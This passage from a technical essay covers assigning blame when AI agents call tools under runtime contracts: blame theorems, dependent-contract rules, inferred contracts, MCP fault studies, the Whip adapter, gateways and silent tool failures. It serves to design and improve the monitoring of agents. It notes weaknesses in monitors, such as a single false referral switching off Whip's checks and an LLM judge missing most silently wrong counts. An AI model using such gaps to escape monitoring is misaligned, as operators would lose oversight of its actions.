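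Approvals need a rule of this kind too, because one "yes" should authorize only one payment. The protections that the Model Context Protocol recommends for `requestState` limit how long someone can reuse a token but do not guarantee that it works only once. The protocol makes the server responsible for enforcing single use where it matters.

### What the blame theorem promises

Under the blame theorem, when a check fails at the boundary between code with more precise types and code with less precise types, the monitor always blames the less precisely typed side. Wadler and Findler (2009) proved this in *Well-typed programs can't be blamed*. For example, "whole number from 0 upwards" is a more precise type than "whole number", which is more precise than "any value".

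One of their examples uses a function that subtracts 2. A type checker has confirmed that it turns integers into integers. The program passes the function through a check that requires its inputs and outputs to be 0 or greater, then applies it to 3 and again to the result. The first call returns 1 and the second returns −1. The monitor blames the function, because both numbers it received, 3 and 1, were acceptable.

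Wadler and Findler's proof considers the two labels separately. It defines one relation between types under which a check can never blame the supplier of a value, and another under which it can never blame the user. Moving a value from a more precise type to a less precise one satisfies the first relation, and moving it the other way satisfies the second. The proof then shows that each step of the program preserves this protection from blame, including the steps that swap labels.

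The theorem does not guarantee that checks will succeed or that precisely typed code is correct. For example, a refund tool that pays twice can have correct types. The theorem also does not cover contracts in which the condition on a function's result depends on its argument, such as the refund tool's postcondition, which compares the rise in the total with the requested amount.

The theorem also does not show that the blamed side contains the mistake. Suppose a programmer gives a tool the type "whole number" for an amount that can include cents. A request for 49.50 then fails the check, and the monitor blames the agent even though the type is wrong.

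The guarantee also requires that a type checker has checked the precisely typed code. Publishing a schema for a tool is not enough, because the tool's code may still return something that doesn't match the schema. When a fully checked tool receives unchecked output from a language model, every type check that fails at that boundary will be blamed on the agent. Counting these failures is therefore not a way to determine whether the agent or the tool makes more mistakes overall.

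## What if the contract itself is wrong?

Whoever writes a contract can make mistakes, and the monitor may then blame an agent or a tool that did nothing wrong. As a partial remedy, programming-language researchers treat the contract author as a third party that the monitor can also blame.

### When a postcondition calls the callback

A dependent contract has a postcondition that refers to the argument of the call. The refund tool's contract is dependent, but its postcondition only compares numbers. If the argument is a callback, the postcondition may call it, and the contract itself can then break the callback's precondition.

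Dimoulas and colleagues give the example of a function that takes another function, f, and returns its derivative. The postcondition picks some random numbers, estimates the derivative at each one by calling f at two nearby points, and compares the estimate with the returned function's answer. But f accepts only real numbers, so if the random number generator produced a complex number, the contract would call f improperly, even though neither party had made a mistake.

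### Lax, picky and indy

There are three ways to enforce such a contract. They differ in what the monitor gives to the postcondition's code. Here (x : A) → B(x) stands for a dependent contract with condition A on the argument x and condition B(x) on the result:

```
mon[k, l]((x : A) → B(x), f)
    becomes   λx. mon[k, l](B(…), f(mon[l, k](A, x)))
```

As before, k is the supplier of f and l is its user. A further label, j, stands for the contract itself.

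| Rule | What replaces the dots | Who is blamed if the postcondition misuses x |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | x | No one |
| Picky | mon[l, k](A, x) | k, the supplier of f |
| Indy | mon[l, j](A, x) | j, the contract |

The lax rule comes from Findler and Felleisen's original system. It passes the callback to the contract's code without a wrapper, on the view that both parties have agreed to the contract and can trust its code. Contract code may be faulty, so Blume and McAllester proposed the picky rule in 2006. It wraps the callback but uses the same labels as for the function's own calls. Dimoulas and colleagues introduced the indy rule, which keeps the wrapper but labels the contract as an independent party.

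Their first example shows the difference. The tool receives a callback, calls it with 42 and returns the result. The agent's callback returns whatever number it receives. The contract requires the callback to receive and return positive numbers, and the postcondition requires the callback to return a number greater than −1 when called with 0.

The tool calls the callback with 42, which is positive, and gets 42 back. So far, neither side has broken the contract. Then the postcondition calls the callback with 0, which is not positive. Under the lax rule, nothing checks this call. The callback returns 0, which is more than −1, and the program returns 42. Under the picky rule, the wrapper rejects the 0 and the monitor blames the tool, although the tool passed the callback only 42. Under the indy rule, the monitor blames the contract.

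In their second example, the agent supplies the function that has the dependent contract, and the tool calls it. The contract makes the same mistake with 0, but the picky rule now blames the agent:

| Rule | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | Returns 42 | Returns 42 |
| Picky | Blames the tool | Blames the agent |
| Indy | Blames the contract | Blames the contract |
| Indy, contract counted as the tool's | Blames the tool | Blames the tool |
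| Indy, contract counted as the agent's | Blames the agent | Blames the agent |

The last two rows cover contracts that belong to one of the parties. When a Racket module attaches contracts to the functions it exports, the monitor uses that module's name as the contract label, so the supplier is responsible for mistakes in the contract's code. A module can also attach contracts to functions it imports, which makes the importing module responsible. The separate label suits a contract independent of both sides, such as an interface that two modules share.

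Dimoulas and colleagues also built an editor plug-in that shows a party its obligations in red and what it can rely on in green. When the supplier owns the derivative contract, the conditions on the returned function appear in yellow, which means they are both obligations and things the supplier can rely on. The supplier has to make that function work, and the contract's postcondition has to call it properly.

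### When is blame correct?

Dimoulas and colleagues propose a test for any system that assigns blame. The monitor may blame a party only if that party controlled the flow of the offending value into the check that failed. In the first example, the offending value, 0, came from the contract's code. The tool had no control over it, so the picky verdict is wrong.

The precise definition of correct blame uses extra information attached to the program. Each value is labeled with the parties that produced it or passed it on, and each flat condition is labeled with the parties responsible for meeting it. A system is "blame correct" if, whenever it tests a flat condition, the party it would blame owns the value and is among those responsible for the condition. The labels don't affect what the program computes, so they provide an independent way to check whether the monitor blames the right party.

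They prove that the lax and indy rules meet the standard and that the picky rule does not, even if contracts are relabelled. Their counterexample is a contract whose code calls two functions, one from each side. One of the resulting checks is correct only if the contract belongs to the user, and the other only if it belongs to the supplier.

The lax rule avoids blaming the wrong party partly by checking less. The indy rule assigns blame correctly and still reports an error in exactly the same programs as the picky rule. Racket gained an indy form of dependent contract as a result.

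The same problem could arise with `settle`, the tool that asks for the agent's approval before it pays a refund. Suppose a contract author wants to ensure that the tool reports "paid" only if the agent approved. The postcondition calls `approve` again but mistakenly passes the order's new refunded total instead of the latest refund. The shop had already refunded 30 euros, the agent approved another 70, and the tool paid them. The postcondition therefore calls `approve(100)`, which is over the callback's limit of 90.

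The picky rule blames the tool for this call, and the indy rule blames the contract. The lax rule lets the call through. If the callback then returns "no", the postcondition fails and the monitor blames the tool, even though the tool never called the callback with 100 euros. This still meets the formal standard, because the value being checked, the report "paid", came from the tool.

Even with the right amount, the second call would be a poor idea. The callback may ask a person, who would have to answer the same question twice and might change their mind. It would be better for the monitor to record the first answer and the postcondition to read it.

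### Conditions that are simply wrong

The indy rule catches contract code that misuses a value. It cannot catch a condition that uses every value properly but requires the wrong thing. The derivative contract contains a mistake of this kind. As printed by Dimoulas and colleagues, it estimates the slope as

(f(x − ε) − f(x + ε)) / 2ε

where ε is a small distance. The subtraction is the wrong way round. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, with ε = 1, the formula gives (4 − 16) / 2 = −6, but the slope is 6. A tool that returned the correct derivative would fail this check at any tolerance below 12. All three rules would blame the tool, because the contract calls both functions with acceptable numbers.

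A mistaken condition can be too strict or too lenient, and each error distorts the verdict differently:

| Mistake in the contract | Effect on blame |
|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | The monitor blames the agent for a proper request |
| Precondition too lenient | An improper request passes, and the monitor blames the tool if it cannot deliver |
| Postcondition too strict | The monitor blames the tool for failing to do something it never offered |
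| Postcondition too lenient | The monitor misses a failure of the tool |

A contract that is too strict is easier to notice than one that is too lenient, because people complain when their working software is flagged, whereas a lenient postcondition produces no report.

### Who is the contract author?

A tool's contract could come from the tool's vendor, the agent's developer or a model that inferred it. If the vendor publishes the contract with the tool, it makes sense to count the contract as part of the tool. The vendor is then responsible for mistakes in the contract's code as well as in the tool, and can correct both.

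A developer who writes a contract for somebody else's tool has weaker grounds for blaming the tool, because the contract is partly a guess about what the tool does and the vendor may never have seen it. If the postcondition fails, the monitor blames the tool, but the developer should check the condition against the vendor's documentation before complaining. Two developers could also write different contracts for the same tool and get opposite verdicts on the same call.

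A contract inferred by a model needs its own label, which is useful only if it identifies someone who can correct the contract, such as the team that ran the model and accepted its output.

### Contracts inferred by a model

*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested how well language models can infer a tool's contract from the information available about the tool. Each contract lists the information the tool needs and the information it produces, along with a risk level and sometimes a cost. For instance, a tool that updates a calendar might need an event identifier, produce an updated event and have a high risk level.

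They used 100 synthetic tools with reference contracts and gave the models increasing amounts of evidence. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of inferred items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. A score of 1 is perfect. These are averages across models:

| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Exact match with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
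| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| Plus schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |

With schemas and documentation, the models' preconditions were almost perfect, but their scores for effects fell, partly because documentation describes results for human readers. Several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of a particular event.

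Execution traces, which record the state before and after a call, helped with this. With both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98 for effects, and 77% of its contracts matched the reference exactly. Some of the remaining differences were harmless, such as an extra field.

Babu and Iyer used the contracts to decide which tools an agent could see at each step. Across 102 tasks, agents succeeded 98% of the time with the inferred contracts, 99% with the reference contracts and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools. This is good evidence that inferred contracts can help an agent choose tools, but much weaker evidence that they can support blame assignment, because the experiment simulated the tools' results and did not use the contracts to check calls.

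The contract format is also too simple for a case like the refund tool. It can require an order number for a refund, but it can't cap the amount at 90 euros. The models also had to use a fixed vocabulary of states, which someone would need to define for a real system.

Another problem is that traces show what a tool does, which may differ from what it should do. If the refund tool paid twice in every recorded call, a model could infer that the total rises by twice the requested amount. A monitor with that postcondition would accept the double payments and blame the tool once somebody fixed it. The traces in this experiment came mainly from successful runs, so they also contain little evidence of when a call is improper. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review inferred contracts, especially for actions such as sending, deleting or sharing.

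### When the schema and the code disagree

Most tools already have a simple contract, their schema, and it can be wrong too. A tool server publishes the schema, but separate code handles the requests. Suppose a refund tool's schema names the amount field `amount`, but the code reads `amount_cents`. The tool will then reject a request from an agent that followed the schema.

The agent could see only the schema, so the call should be judged against the schema, and the tool is at fault. A monitor with conditions copied from the code would blame the agent instead. If the same vendor wrote the schema and the code, it is responsible either way, but still has to work out which to change.

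Three studies from 2026 give some idea of how often such faults occur in practice. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, examined 407 closed bug reports about MCP servers written in Python. They assigned 419 fault labels, since some reports described more than one fault. The categories closest to a disagreement between schema and code are these:

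| Fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Tool declared or registered incorrectly, including errors in its schema | 16 |
| Inputs that do not match the declared parameters | 14 |
| Outdated or mismatched function signatures and argument parsing | 7 |
| Results in a structure or format that the other side does not expect | 7 |

Together they make up 44 of the 419 labels, or about 11%. That is an upper estimate for these categories, because they also include other problems, such as a tool registered at the wrong time. Many of the other faults concerned installation, connections and settings, which a contract on a single call would not cover.

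*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) found a larger share of data and schema faults. Of the 833 discussions of runtime faults it classified, 147, or about 18%, concerned data and schemas, and 192 concerned tools. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because this one excluded faults in building and installing servers. It also selected the repositories with the most fault reports, so its figures do not show how common these faults are across all MCP servers.

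In one of their cases, a tool called `build_context` returned results that lacked fields its own output schema required and had a date in the wrong format. A monitor can blame the tool here without any information about its purpose.

In a harder case, a language model service returned a null (empty) value where a program expected text. The interface allowed null, so the service had kept to the contract, and the program failed because it assumed something the contract did not guarantee. But if the interface's author never meant to allow null, the contract was too lenient and the author is at fault. The monitor cannot determine whether to blame the program or the author, because that depends on what the author intended.

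The third study, *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), looks at how developers fixed such faults. It classified 197 repairs from the same 407 reports, so it is not independent evidence of how often the faults occur. Of these repairs, 29 concerned tool schemas and discovery, and 15 of those corrected a tool's signature, the most common single type of repair in the study. Some of these schemas were consistent with the code but used a form that the agent's software could not accept.

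Repairs in this group changed a median of three files and 77 lines, compared with one file and 12 lines for documentation repairs. A developer may have to change the published schema, the code that registers the tool and the function that handles requests. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that development kits could compare all three automatically before release, which would remove many disagreements between them.

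### When a tool changes

A correct contract can become wrong when the vendor updates the tool. Agents may still rely on the old version because a developer wrote their instructions or tested their workflows with it. The update is safe for them if the new version requires no more than the old one and guarantees no less.

This rule comes from research on behavioural subtyping, which concerns when one kind of object can replace another without disturbing the programs that use it. Findler applies it to classes and interfaces in object-oriented languages. In terms of tool versions, it requires two implications to hold for every request:

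old precondition → new precondition

new postcondition → old postcondition

Suppose the refund tool currently accepts any amount above 0 and up to what remains on the order. These are four possible updates:

| Change in the new version | Effect | Safe for existing agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a request for 0 euros and leaves the total unchanged | Demands less | Yes |
| Also sends the customer a receipt | Promises more | Yes |
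| Accepts at most 50 euros per request | Demands more | No |
| Reports "done" before the refund reaches the ledger | Promises less | No |

Suppose an order has 90 euros left, and an agent relying on the old contract asks for 80. The request meets the old precondition but exceeds the new 50-euro limit. A monitor that checks only the new contract blames the agent, even though the agent did what the old contract required. Whoever wrote the new version is at fault, because they presented it as a replacement for the old one when it was not.

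Findler calls this a hierarchy error and treats it as a separate kind of violation from failed preconditions and postconditions. In one of his examples, a programmer named Guy writes an interface that accepts numbers above 0 and an extension of it that accepts only numbers above 10. Another programmer, James, relies on the original interface and passes 5 to an object that implements the extension. Findler blames Guy, even though Guy wrote none of the code that ran.

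Older contract checkers got such cases wrong. Findler examined six tools for Java that joined the old and new preconditions with "or", so a call had to satisfy only one of them. This made every new version look compatible. In one test, a display accepted messages of fewer than 4 characters, and a new version added a prefix to each message, which left less room for the text. The checker let a program send "abc" to the new version, which added its prefix and passed the result, now too long, to the original display code. The checker then blamed that internal call, which would send a programmer looking in the wrong place.

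The error can also surface much later. In another of Findler's examples, an old class stores any number above 0, while the new one accepts and returns only numbers above 10. A program stores 5, which passes because it meets the old precondition. When the program reads the number back, possibly days later, the result breaks the new postcondition. The checker blames the new class's author, who is at fault, but it gives the wrong reason and reports the error long after the call that revealed the problem.

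A monitor can avoid these mistakes by testing the old and new conditions separately. The new version's author is at fault if a request meets the old precondition but not the new one, or if a result meets the new postcondition but not the old one. As with any runtime check, an incompatible change can go unnoticed until an agent sends a request that exposes it.

The monitor also needs a record of which version the agent relied on. If the harness fetched the new contract before the call, the agent could see the 50-euro limit, and a request for 80 euros is the agent's fault. A vendor that needs a stricter limit can offer the new version as a separate tool and keep the old one running while agents switch over. Because the new tool isn't offered as a replacement for the old one, its stricter precondition breaks no rule.

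Updates to the software that tools depend on also cause faults. Taraghi and colleagues traced 49 faults to the libraries and other programs that MCP servers depend on. About 16% of these involved changes incompatible with earlier versions, and in another 12%, developers had pinned the server to a particular library version to avoid a newly introduced fault. If such an update made a tool fail, a contract between agent and tool would blame the tool, because the library's author is not a party to that contract.

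## How can fault be assigned between separate services when only some are monitored?

An agent and its tools rarely share a monitor. A tool server may run on another company's machines, in a language that the agent's developer does not know, and its owner may not use contracts. The wrappers that catch a bad callback inside one program do not help between separate services, because these exchange text instead of functions. A server refers an agent to a second server by sending a web address, which does not specify how the second server should behave.

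*Whip* (Waye, Chong and Dimoulas, 2017) is a contract monitor that works when only some services use it and leaves their code unchanged. It predates MCP by seven years, but it is the closest worked-out system for the problem that agents and tool servers now have.

### How Whip monitors a service from outside

Whip's monitor is an adapter, a program that runs next to one service and intercepts its network traffic. The adapter reads the messages going in and out but never the service's code. All adapters use the same file of contracts, along with a description of the message format that lets them find the arguments and results in the raw data. When a check fails, the adapter logs the violation and lets the message continue.

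Whip's contracts have preconditions and postconditions. They can also state that an address in a message belongs to a service with a particular contract. An adapter that reads such a message starts checking traffic to and from that address.

Each adapter keeps a blame registry and a confirmation mapping. The blame registry lists the contract that each known service should meet, with the blame labels of those responsible for the claim that the contract applies. It also has an entry for every open request, so the adapter can find the right contract and labels when the reply arrives. The confirmation mapping records whether a service has accepted its contract or someone else has merely claimed that it applies.

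A blame label identifies one adapter and therefore the service next to it. Services without adapters have no labels of their own, so Whip uses the symbol †, meaning "unknown", for all of them.

### Whom Whip blames

If a request breaks a precondition, Whip blames the sender. The sender's name appears in the log if the sender's own adapter made the check. If only the receiver has an adapter, † appears instead.

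If a reply breaks a postcondition, Whip blames whoever vouched for the service that sent it. To vouch for a service is to introduce the claim that it will meet the contract. The label depends on how the claim first reached the registry:

| Origin of the claim | Label |
|---|---|
| A service with an adapter sends a request that relies on a new claim | That service |
| A service with an adapter names another service in a request | The service that sent the request |
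| A service names another service in a reply | The labels already attached to the request it is answering |
| A request arrives from a service without a known adapter | † |

When two adapters have identified each other, they attach their blame labels to the messages and remove the labels before the messages reach the services. The requesting service's adapter checks the precondition, and the replying service's adapter checks the postcondition. An adapter that has not identified one at the other end makes both checks itself.

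*MCPGuard* (2026) presents a method for finding MCP development kits that accept messages that violate the protocol's specification. Because a server may be built with such a kit, an agent's harness should not rely on the server's software to enforce even the protocol's basic rules.

### Server1 refers the client to Server2

Waye and colleagues explain their rules using Evernote, a service that stores users' notes. A user's own notes are on Server1, but a notebook shared by someone else may be on Server2. To open it, the client first asks Server1 for a list of shared notebooks. Server1 replies with the address of Server2 and a key, k. The client then presents k to Server2, which should grant it access.

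The message format can require the address and the key to be text. The Whip contract also requires the address to belong to a note store that accepts the key.

Suppose Server2 rejects the key k. Waye and colleagues argue that Server1 is at fault, because it promised that every service on its list would meet a contract that Server2 never agreed to. Server2's other clients may depend on its present behaviour, so Server1 should be fixed to return a service that accepts k. The same reasoning applies when one function returns another, because the first function's contract covers what the second does later.

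However, the label in Whip's log may not be Server1's. If the client's developer configured Server1 as a note store, the adapter records the following:

| Event | Claim in the registry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The client contacts Server1 | Server1 is a note store | Client |
| Server1 replies with an address and k | Server2 is a note store that accepts k | Client |
| Server2 rejects k | The second claim has failed | Client |

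Whip traces the claim about Server2 back through Server1 to whoever vouched for Server1, in this case the client. Server1's label would appear if Server1 had an adapter known to the client's adapter and had already vouched for Server2, for example by using k there. In the Evernote case study, the researchers could not install adapters on Evernote's servers.

The client can also cause the failure alone, by presenting a key that no server gave it. The registry has no claim that Server2 accepts this key, so the client's request adds one under the client's label. If Server2 rejects the key, Whip blames the client, which in this case did make the mistake. The rule is useful for agents because a language model can generate a plausible order number or key that no tool returned.

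### Is Server2 really innocent?

Many people would blame Server2, since it sent the bad reply. Whether they are right depends on what Server2 had agreed to do.

Suppose Server1 lists the address of a weather service by mistake. The weather service rejects the key, as it should, and only Server1 needs to change anything. Whip's argument correctly assigns the fault to Server1, while a rule that blamed whoever sent the bad reply would blame the weather service.

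Now suppose Server2 is a genuine note store that accepted k yesterday, but a faulty update makes it reject k today. Server1's list is correct, and the defect is in Server2. Server1 has still broken its contract with the client, much as a building contractor is responsible to a customer for a subcontractor's bad wiring. But blaming Server1 leads to a repair only if Server1 and Server2 have their own contract that somebody can check.

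Whip's confirmation mapping can show that Server2 accepted the contract, but this does not move the blame to Server2. The client's adapter sends its labels with the request, and Server2's adapter uses those labels if the reply breaks the contract. The log entry also names the service that sent the reply. An investigator needs both the service name, to see where the failure appeared, and the label, to see where the client's reliance on Server2 came from.

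Waye and colleagues prove that Whip meets a version of the correct-blame criterion. They use a separate record of how each claim entered the registry and show that the labels in the log always agree with that record. Whip therefore follows the chain of vouching correctly, but whether vouching is the right basis for blame is still debatable.

### What Whip found and what it cost

Waye and colleagues wrote contracts for Evernote, Twitter and Xfcc, a standard for playing correspondence chess online. One of the Twitter contracts requires a program that reposts a message to use an identifier from an earlier Twitter response. If the program uses a made-up identifier and Twitter returns an error because the message does not exist, Whip blames the program.

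The chess contracts exposed faults in existing software. Two popular servers answered an invalid game number with a database error page instead of the documented error code. A popular client could not interpret the return code, so an invalid move looked successful to the player.

The researchers also used a contract to enforce the rule that a player may accept a draw only on the move right after the opponent offers it. The contract checks each acceptance against the server's list of games, which shows whether an offer is open and how many moves have been played. If a client accepts an offer that was never made or has expired, Whip blames the client.

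To measure the cost, they used simulated versions of the three services on one computer and gave every service an adapter:

| Average per request | Twitter | Chess | Evernote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added time | 22 ms | 55 ms | 59 ms |
| Added network traffic | 50 bytes | 54 bytes | 70 bytes |
| Growth of the adapter's records on disk | 6.8 kB | 1.7 kB | 3.3 kB |

The adapter adds about 59 milliseconds per call, which is around 5% of the time the real services take to respond. For an agent that makes 300 calls in a row, the added delay comes to about 18 seconds. The delay did not grow with the number of requests, but records accumulated because the prototype never deletes them.

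If traffic is encrypted, the adapter must be able to decrypt it, and in the prototype the system's administrator has to install Whip's own security certificate as trusted. Anyone who took over the adapter could then read everything the service sends.

### Monitors for message channels

Related research uses session types, which specify the order, direction and type of the messages on a channel between two programs. Like Whip, systems based on session types have to assign blame when one program passes a connection to another.

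*Chaperone Contracts for Higher-Order Sessions* (Melgratti and Padovani, 2017) gives an example with three programs. Source offers a channel that delivers any two whole numbers. User opens this channel and passes it to Operator, which divides the first number by the second to find the remainder, so its contract requires the second number not to be 0. If Source sends 0 as the second number, the monitor blames User for passing on a channel that guaranteed less than Operator required. Source is not at fault because its contract allowed it to send 0.

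User is in a position like Server1's, and here the blame label names it directly. Melgratti and Padovani prove that a program that honours the contracts of all the channels it uses is never blamed, even if other programs are faulty or malicious. They also show that whenever a monitor at only one end of a channel assigns blame, monitors at both ends would assign the same blame. They conjecture that the two arrangements always give the same verdicts.

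This result is encouraging for agent developers, who can usually monitor only their own end. But it assumes that all the programs have passed a type checker, and nobody can run a type checker on a language model. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) deals with this by enforcing a protocol on the agent while it runs. At each step, the harness offers the model only the tools that the protocol allows and rejects any other call, but it does not control what the tools return.

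*Monitors and Blame Assignment for Higher-Order Session Types* (Jia, Gommerstadt and Pfenning, 2016) assumes that an attacker may have taken over any program. When a program sends a wrong message, the monitor blames that program, the program that started it, and so on back to the first. The paper proves that at least one of the blamed programs must have been compromised.

In the paper's example, a photo-sharing app needs the user's permission to operate the camera. The app starts a helper program to pass the permission on, but the helper sends something else. The app may have started a bad helper, or an attacker may have taken over a good one. The monitor sees the same messages in both cases, so it blames both programs. The same reasoning applies when a main agent starts a sub-agent and the monitor cannot see the sub-agent's instructions.

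Jia and colleagues also compare places to put the monitor. A monitor that relays messages between programs may be unable to identify a message's sender unless it keeps additional records. If each program has its own monitor next to it, others may have no reason to trust that monitor's alarms. The researchers chose to check each message as it enters a trusted queue, where the sender is still known.

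Sometimes a monitor should not name a party. *Session-Typed Concurrent Contracts* (Gommerstadt, Jia and Pfenning, 2018) describes monitors that remember earlier messages. One checks that the two factors a service returns multiply to the original number. When such a check fails, the monitor reports which contract failed. The researchers don't have it blame one party because the check may depend on values from both sides, and because a third program may have connected two programs that each keep their own contracts but are incompatible. Whip does name a party, but Gommerstadt and colleagues point out that it cannot handle contracts that depend on the monitor's memory of earlier messages.

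### When a tool server refers an agent elsewhere

Suppose that the shop's tool server no longer pays refunds itself and that the agent has to use a separate payments server. An order has 90 euros left. The agent makes a proper request for 50 euros, and the payments server rejects it. Under the vouching argument, the party at fault depends on how the agent came to use that server:

| How the agent found the payments server | Who vouched for it |
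|---|---|
| The agent's developer configured it | Agent |
| The shop's server referred the agent to it, under a contract that covers referrals | Shop's server |
| A registry lists it and promises that listed servers meet the refund contract | Registry |
| A registry lists only its name and address | Agent |
| The model took the address from a web page | Agent |

A registry, which is a directory of tool servers, is responsible for what it promises about them. If an entry contains only an address and a description, the registry is at fault only if either is inaccurate. If an agent assumes anything more about the server, the agent is responsible for that assumption.

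Whip's log would again omit part of this chain. If the agent's developer had configured the shop's server, the second row would show the agent's label. A harness could avoid this by recording every link, in this case that the developer configured the shop's server and that the shop's server named the payments server. The log would then resemble the set of suspects that Jia and colleagues use, and an investigator could check each link in turn.

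The harness has to keep this record itself, because MCP requests are now self-contained and nothing in a request to the payments server shows that the address came from an earlier reply by the shop's server.

### Unknown senders and hearsay

Partial monitoring makes some verdicts less useful. Suppose the payments server has a Whip adapter, but the agents that call it do not. One agent requests 100 euros when only 90 are left, and the adapter logs the failed precondition under †. If agents from three companies use the server, that label does not show which agent sent the request. A server that requires callers to log in could record the account instead, which would at least identify the customer whose agent sent it.

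A monitor may also depend on claims it cannot confirm, which Waye and colleagues call "hearsay". If a service has confirmed its contract, the adapter ignores any claims that contradict it. Without a confirmation, two referrals may assign different kinds of contract to the same address. At least one must be wrong, but the adapter cannot tell which, so it stops checking that address. A single false referral could therefore switch off the monitoring of a tool server, and any later violations there would go unlogged.

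Whip's proof also assumes that every adapter reports its labels honestly, which is reasonable inside one company. Between companies, an adapter's operator could have a financial interest in keeping its label out of the log. An agent's developer can reduce this risk by checking both directions and ignoring labels from outside, but then loses the more precise information that other adapters could provide.

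### Could an MCP gateway do this?

A gateway is a program that relays traffic between agents and tool servers. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) lists clients, servers and gateways as the three main roles in MCP software. A company could put a contract monitor in its gateway and cover many tools without changing them.

*Mandato* (2026) describes a gateway with most of the necessary access. The agent connects to the gateway as if it were the tool server, and the gateway connects to the real servers, so every tool listing, call and result passes through it. The servers accept connections only from the gateway, so an agent cannot bypass it. The design also avoids Whip's difficulty with encryption, because each connection ends at the gateway.

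Mandato enforces signed mandates, which state what an agent may do. The gateway in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) also checks authority, for example by tying each approval to a single use. An authorised call can still fail because the tool breaks its contract.

*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) comes closer to contract checking. It compares each request with a stored contract that covers the tool's name, version, input schema and permitted side effects. It does not check results, and it reports which rule failed but not which party was at fault. If a tool described as read-only starts writing to a database but its description stays the same, the request can still pass.

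*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates the two sides more clearly, using contracts that state what the agent's environment must supply and what the agent guarantees in return. In one example, a policy service must provide valid authorisation data, and the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. A monitor can therefore distinguish a failed assumption about the environment from a broken guarantee by the agent. If the environment includes several services, the monitor would still need a separate label for each one to identify which failed.

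No published MCP gateway appears to combine checks on both requests and results with a record of who vouched for each server. These parts exist, and a gateway could keep Whip's registry for all the agents behind it. But the gateway could still inspect only messages, not the ledger, so it would miss a double payment.

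## How can a checker tell that a tool did not do what it reported?

A monitor can blame a tool only for a failure that the monitor can observe, and the tool's reply often does not reveal that it failed.

**Case C.** The shop has again collected 120 euros on the order and refunded 30. The agent requests a refund of 50 euros, which is within the limit of 90. The tool returns "done", but the ledger still shows a total of 30 euros refunded.

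Suppose an agent has already refunded 30 and asks a tool to refund another 50, and the tool replies "done" without issuing the refund. A reply check tests the message that the tool returned. It might require the reply to be either "done" or "failed", so this reply passes. A world check tests the state that the tool should have changed. It requires the refunded total to be 30 + 50 = 80 but finds 30, so the monitor blames the tool.

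Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call the two sources of information the response channel and the effect channel. They can disagree in either direction. After a proper request for 50 euros, the refund contract gives these verdicts:

| Reply | Ledger shows 80 | Ledger still shows 30 |
|---|---|---|
| "done" | No one at fault | Tool at fault (case C) |
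| "failed" | No one at fault, although the reply is false | Tool at fault, although the reply is true |

The checker doesn't flag the false "failed" because the contract allows "done" only if the total rose, but doesn't require "done" whenever it rose. An agent that believes the false reply may request the same refund again. The contract author can catch such replies by requiring "done" if and only if the total rises by the requested amount.

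### Why a closer look at the reply does not help

Case C is an example of a silent fault, a tool failure that returns a well-formed, plausible result and no error. Read-only tools have silent faults too. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records. The agent then presents those 1,000 as "the records".

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter, to each of 15 public research databases that programs can query. Eleven answered at least one mistaken request without reporting an error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search, which was up to 691 times too large.

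Under a contract, the database would be at fault in only some of these cases. If the documentation lists the valid filter names and the agent makes one up, the agent has broken the precondition and the contract requires nothing of the database. The reply looks the same if the documentation gives the wrong name, but then the vendor is at fault, as it is when a schema disagrees with the code.

Dip and colleagues also tested whether a language model acting as a judge could spot wrong counts. In their main test, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. When the judge saw only the ordinary results and could block suspicious ones, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. Showing it the results of extra queries to the same database as well cut the figure to 6.1%. Without those queries, the judge had too little evidence to spot most of the wrong counts.

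A contract monitor can have the same weakness. *ToolGate* (2026) checks a postcondition against the returned result and its own record of the state, then updates that record from the results it accepts. A tool's false report of "done" could pass such a check and enter the record as fact.

### Four ways to get evidence

The most direct method for case C is to read the ledger after the call. Mansoor and colleagues attach to each tool action a verifier that reads the current state and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The verifier has to test the whole postcondition, because one that only checks that a refund record exists would accept a record with the wrong amount.

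The reading should also come from an independent source. If the monitor gets the new total from the refund tool, the tool may calculate 80 from its own faulty records. Reading back requires at least one extra query per call, permission to read the ledger, and a programmer's time to write the verifier. Mansoor and colleagues' procedure would miss case C, because it accepts a reply of "success" at once and runs the verifier only when the reply is ambiguous. A monitor for payments should also run the verifier after "success".

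Reading one order back does not show what happened to other orders. Suppose the tool pays 50 euros on the right order and another 50 on a different customer's. The monitor can detect this by comparing snapshots of the ledger taken before and after the call. *StateForge* (2026), a system that generates practice environments for agents, applies two rules to such comparisons. A read-only tool must leave the state unchanged, and a tool that writes must change only what its contract allows. The first rule would catch a tool described as read-only that has started writing to a database.

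Snapshots take a lot of time and storage when there is a lot of state to copy, and other programs may change the ledger between the two copies. Taking snapshots also requires broad access, which a checker can get in a generated environment but seldom at another company's payment service.

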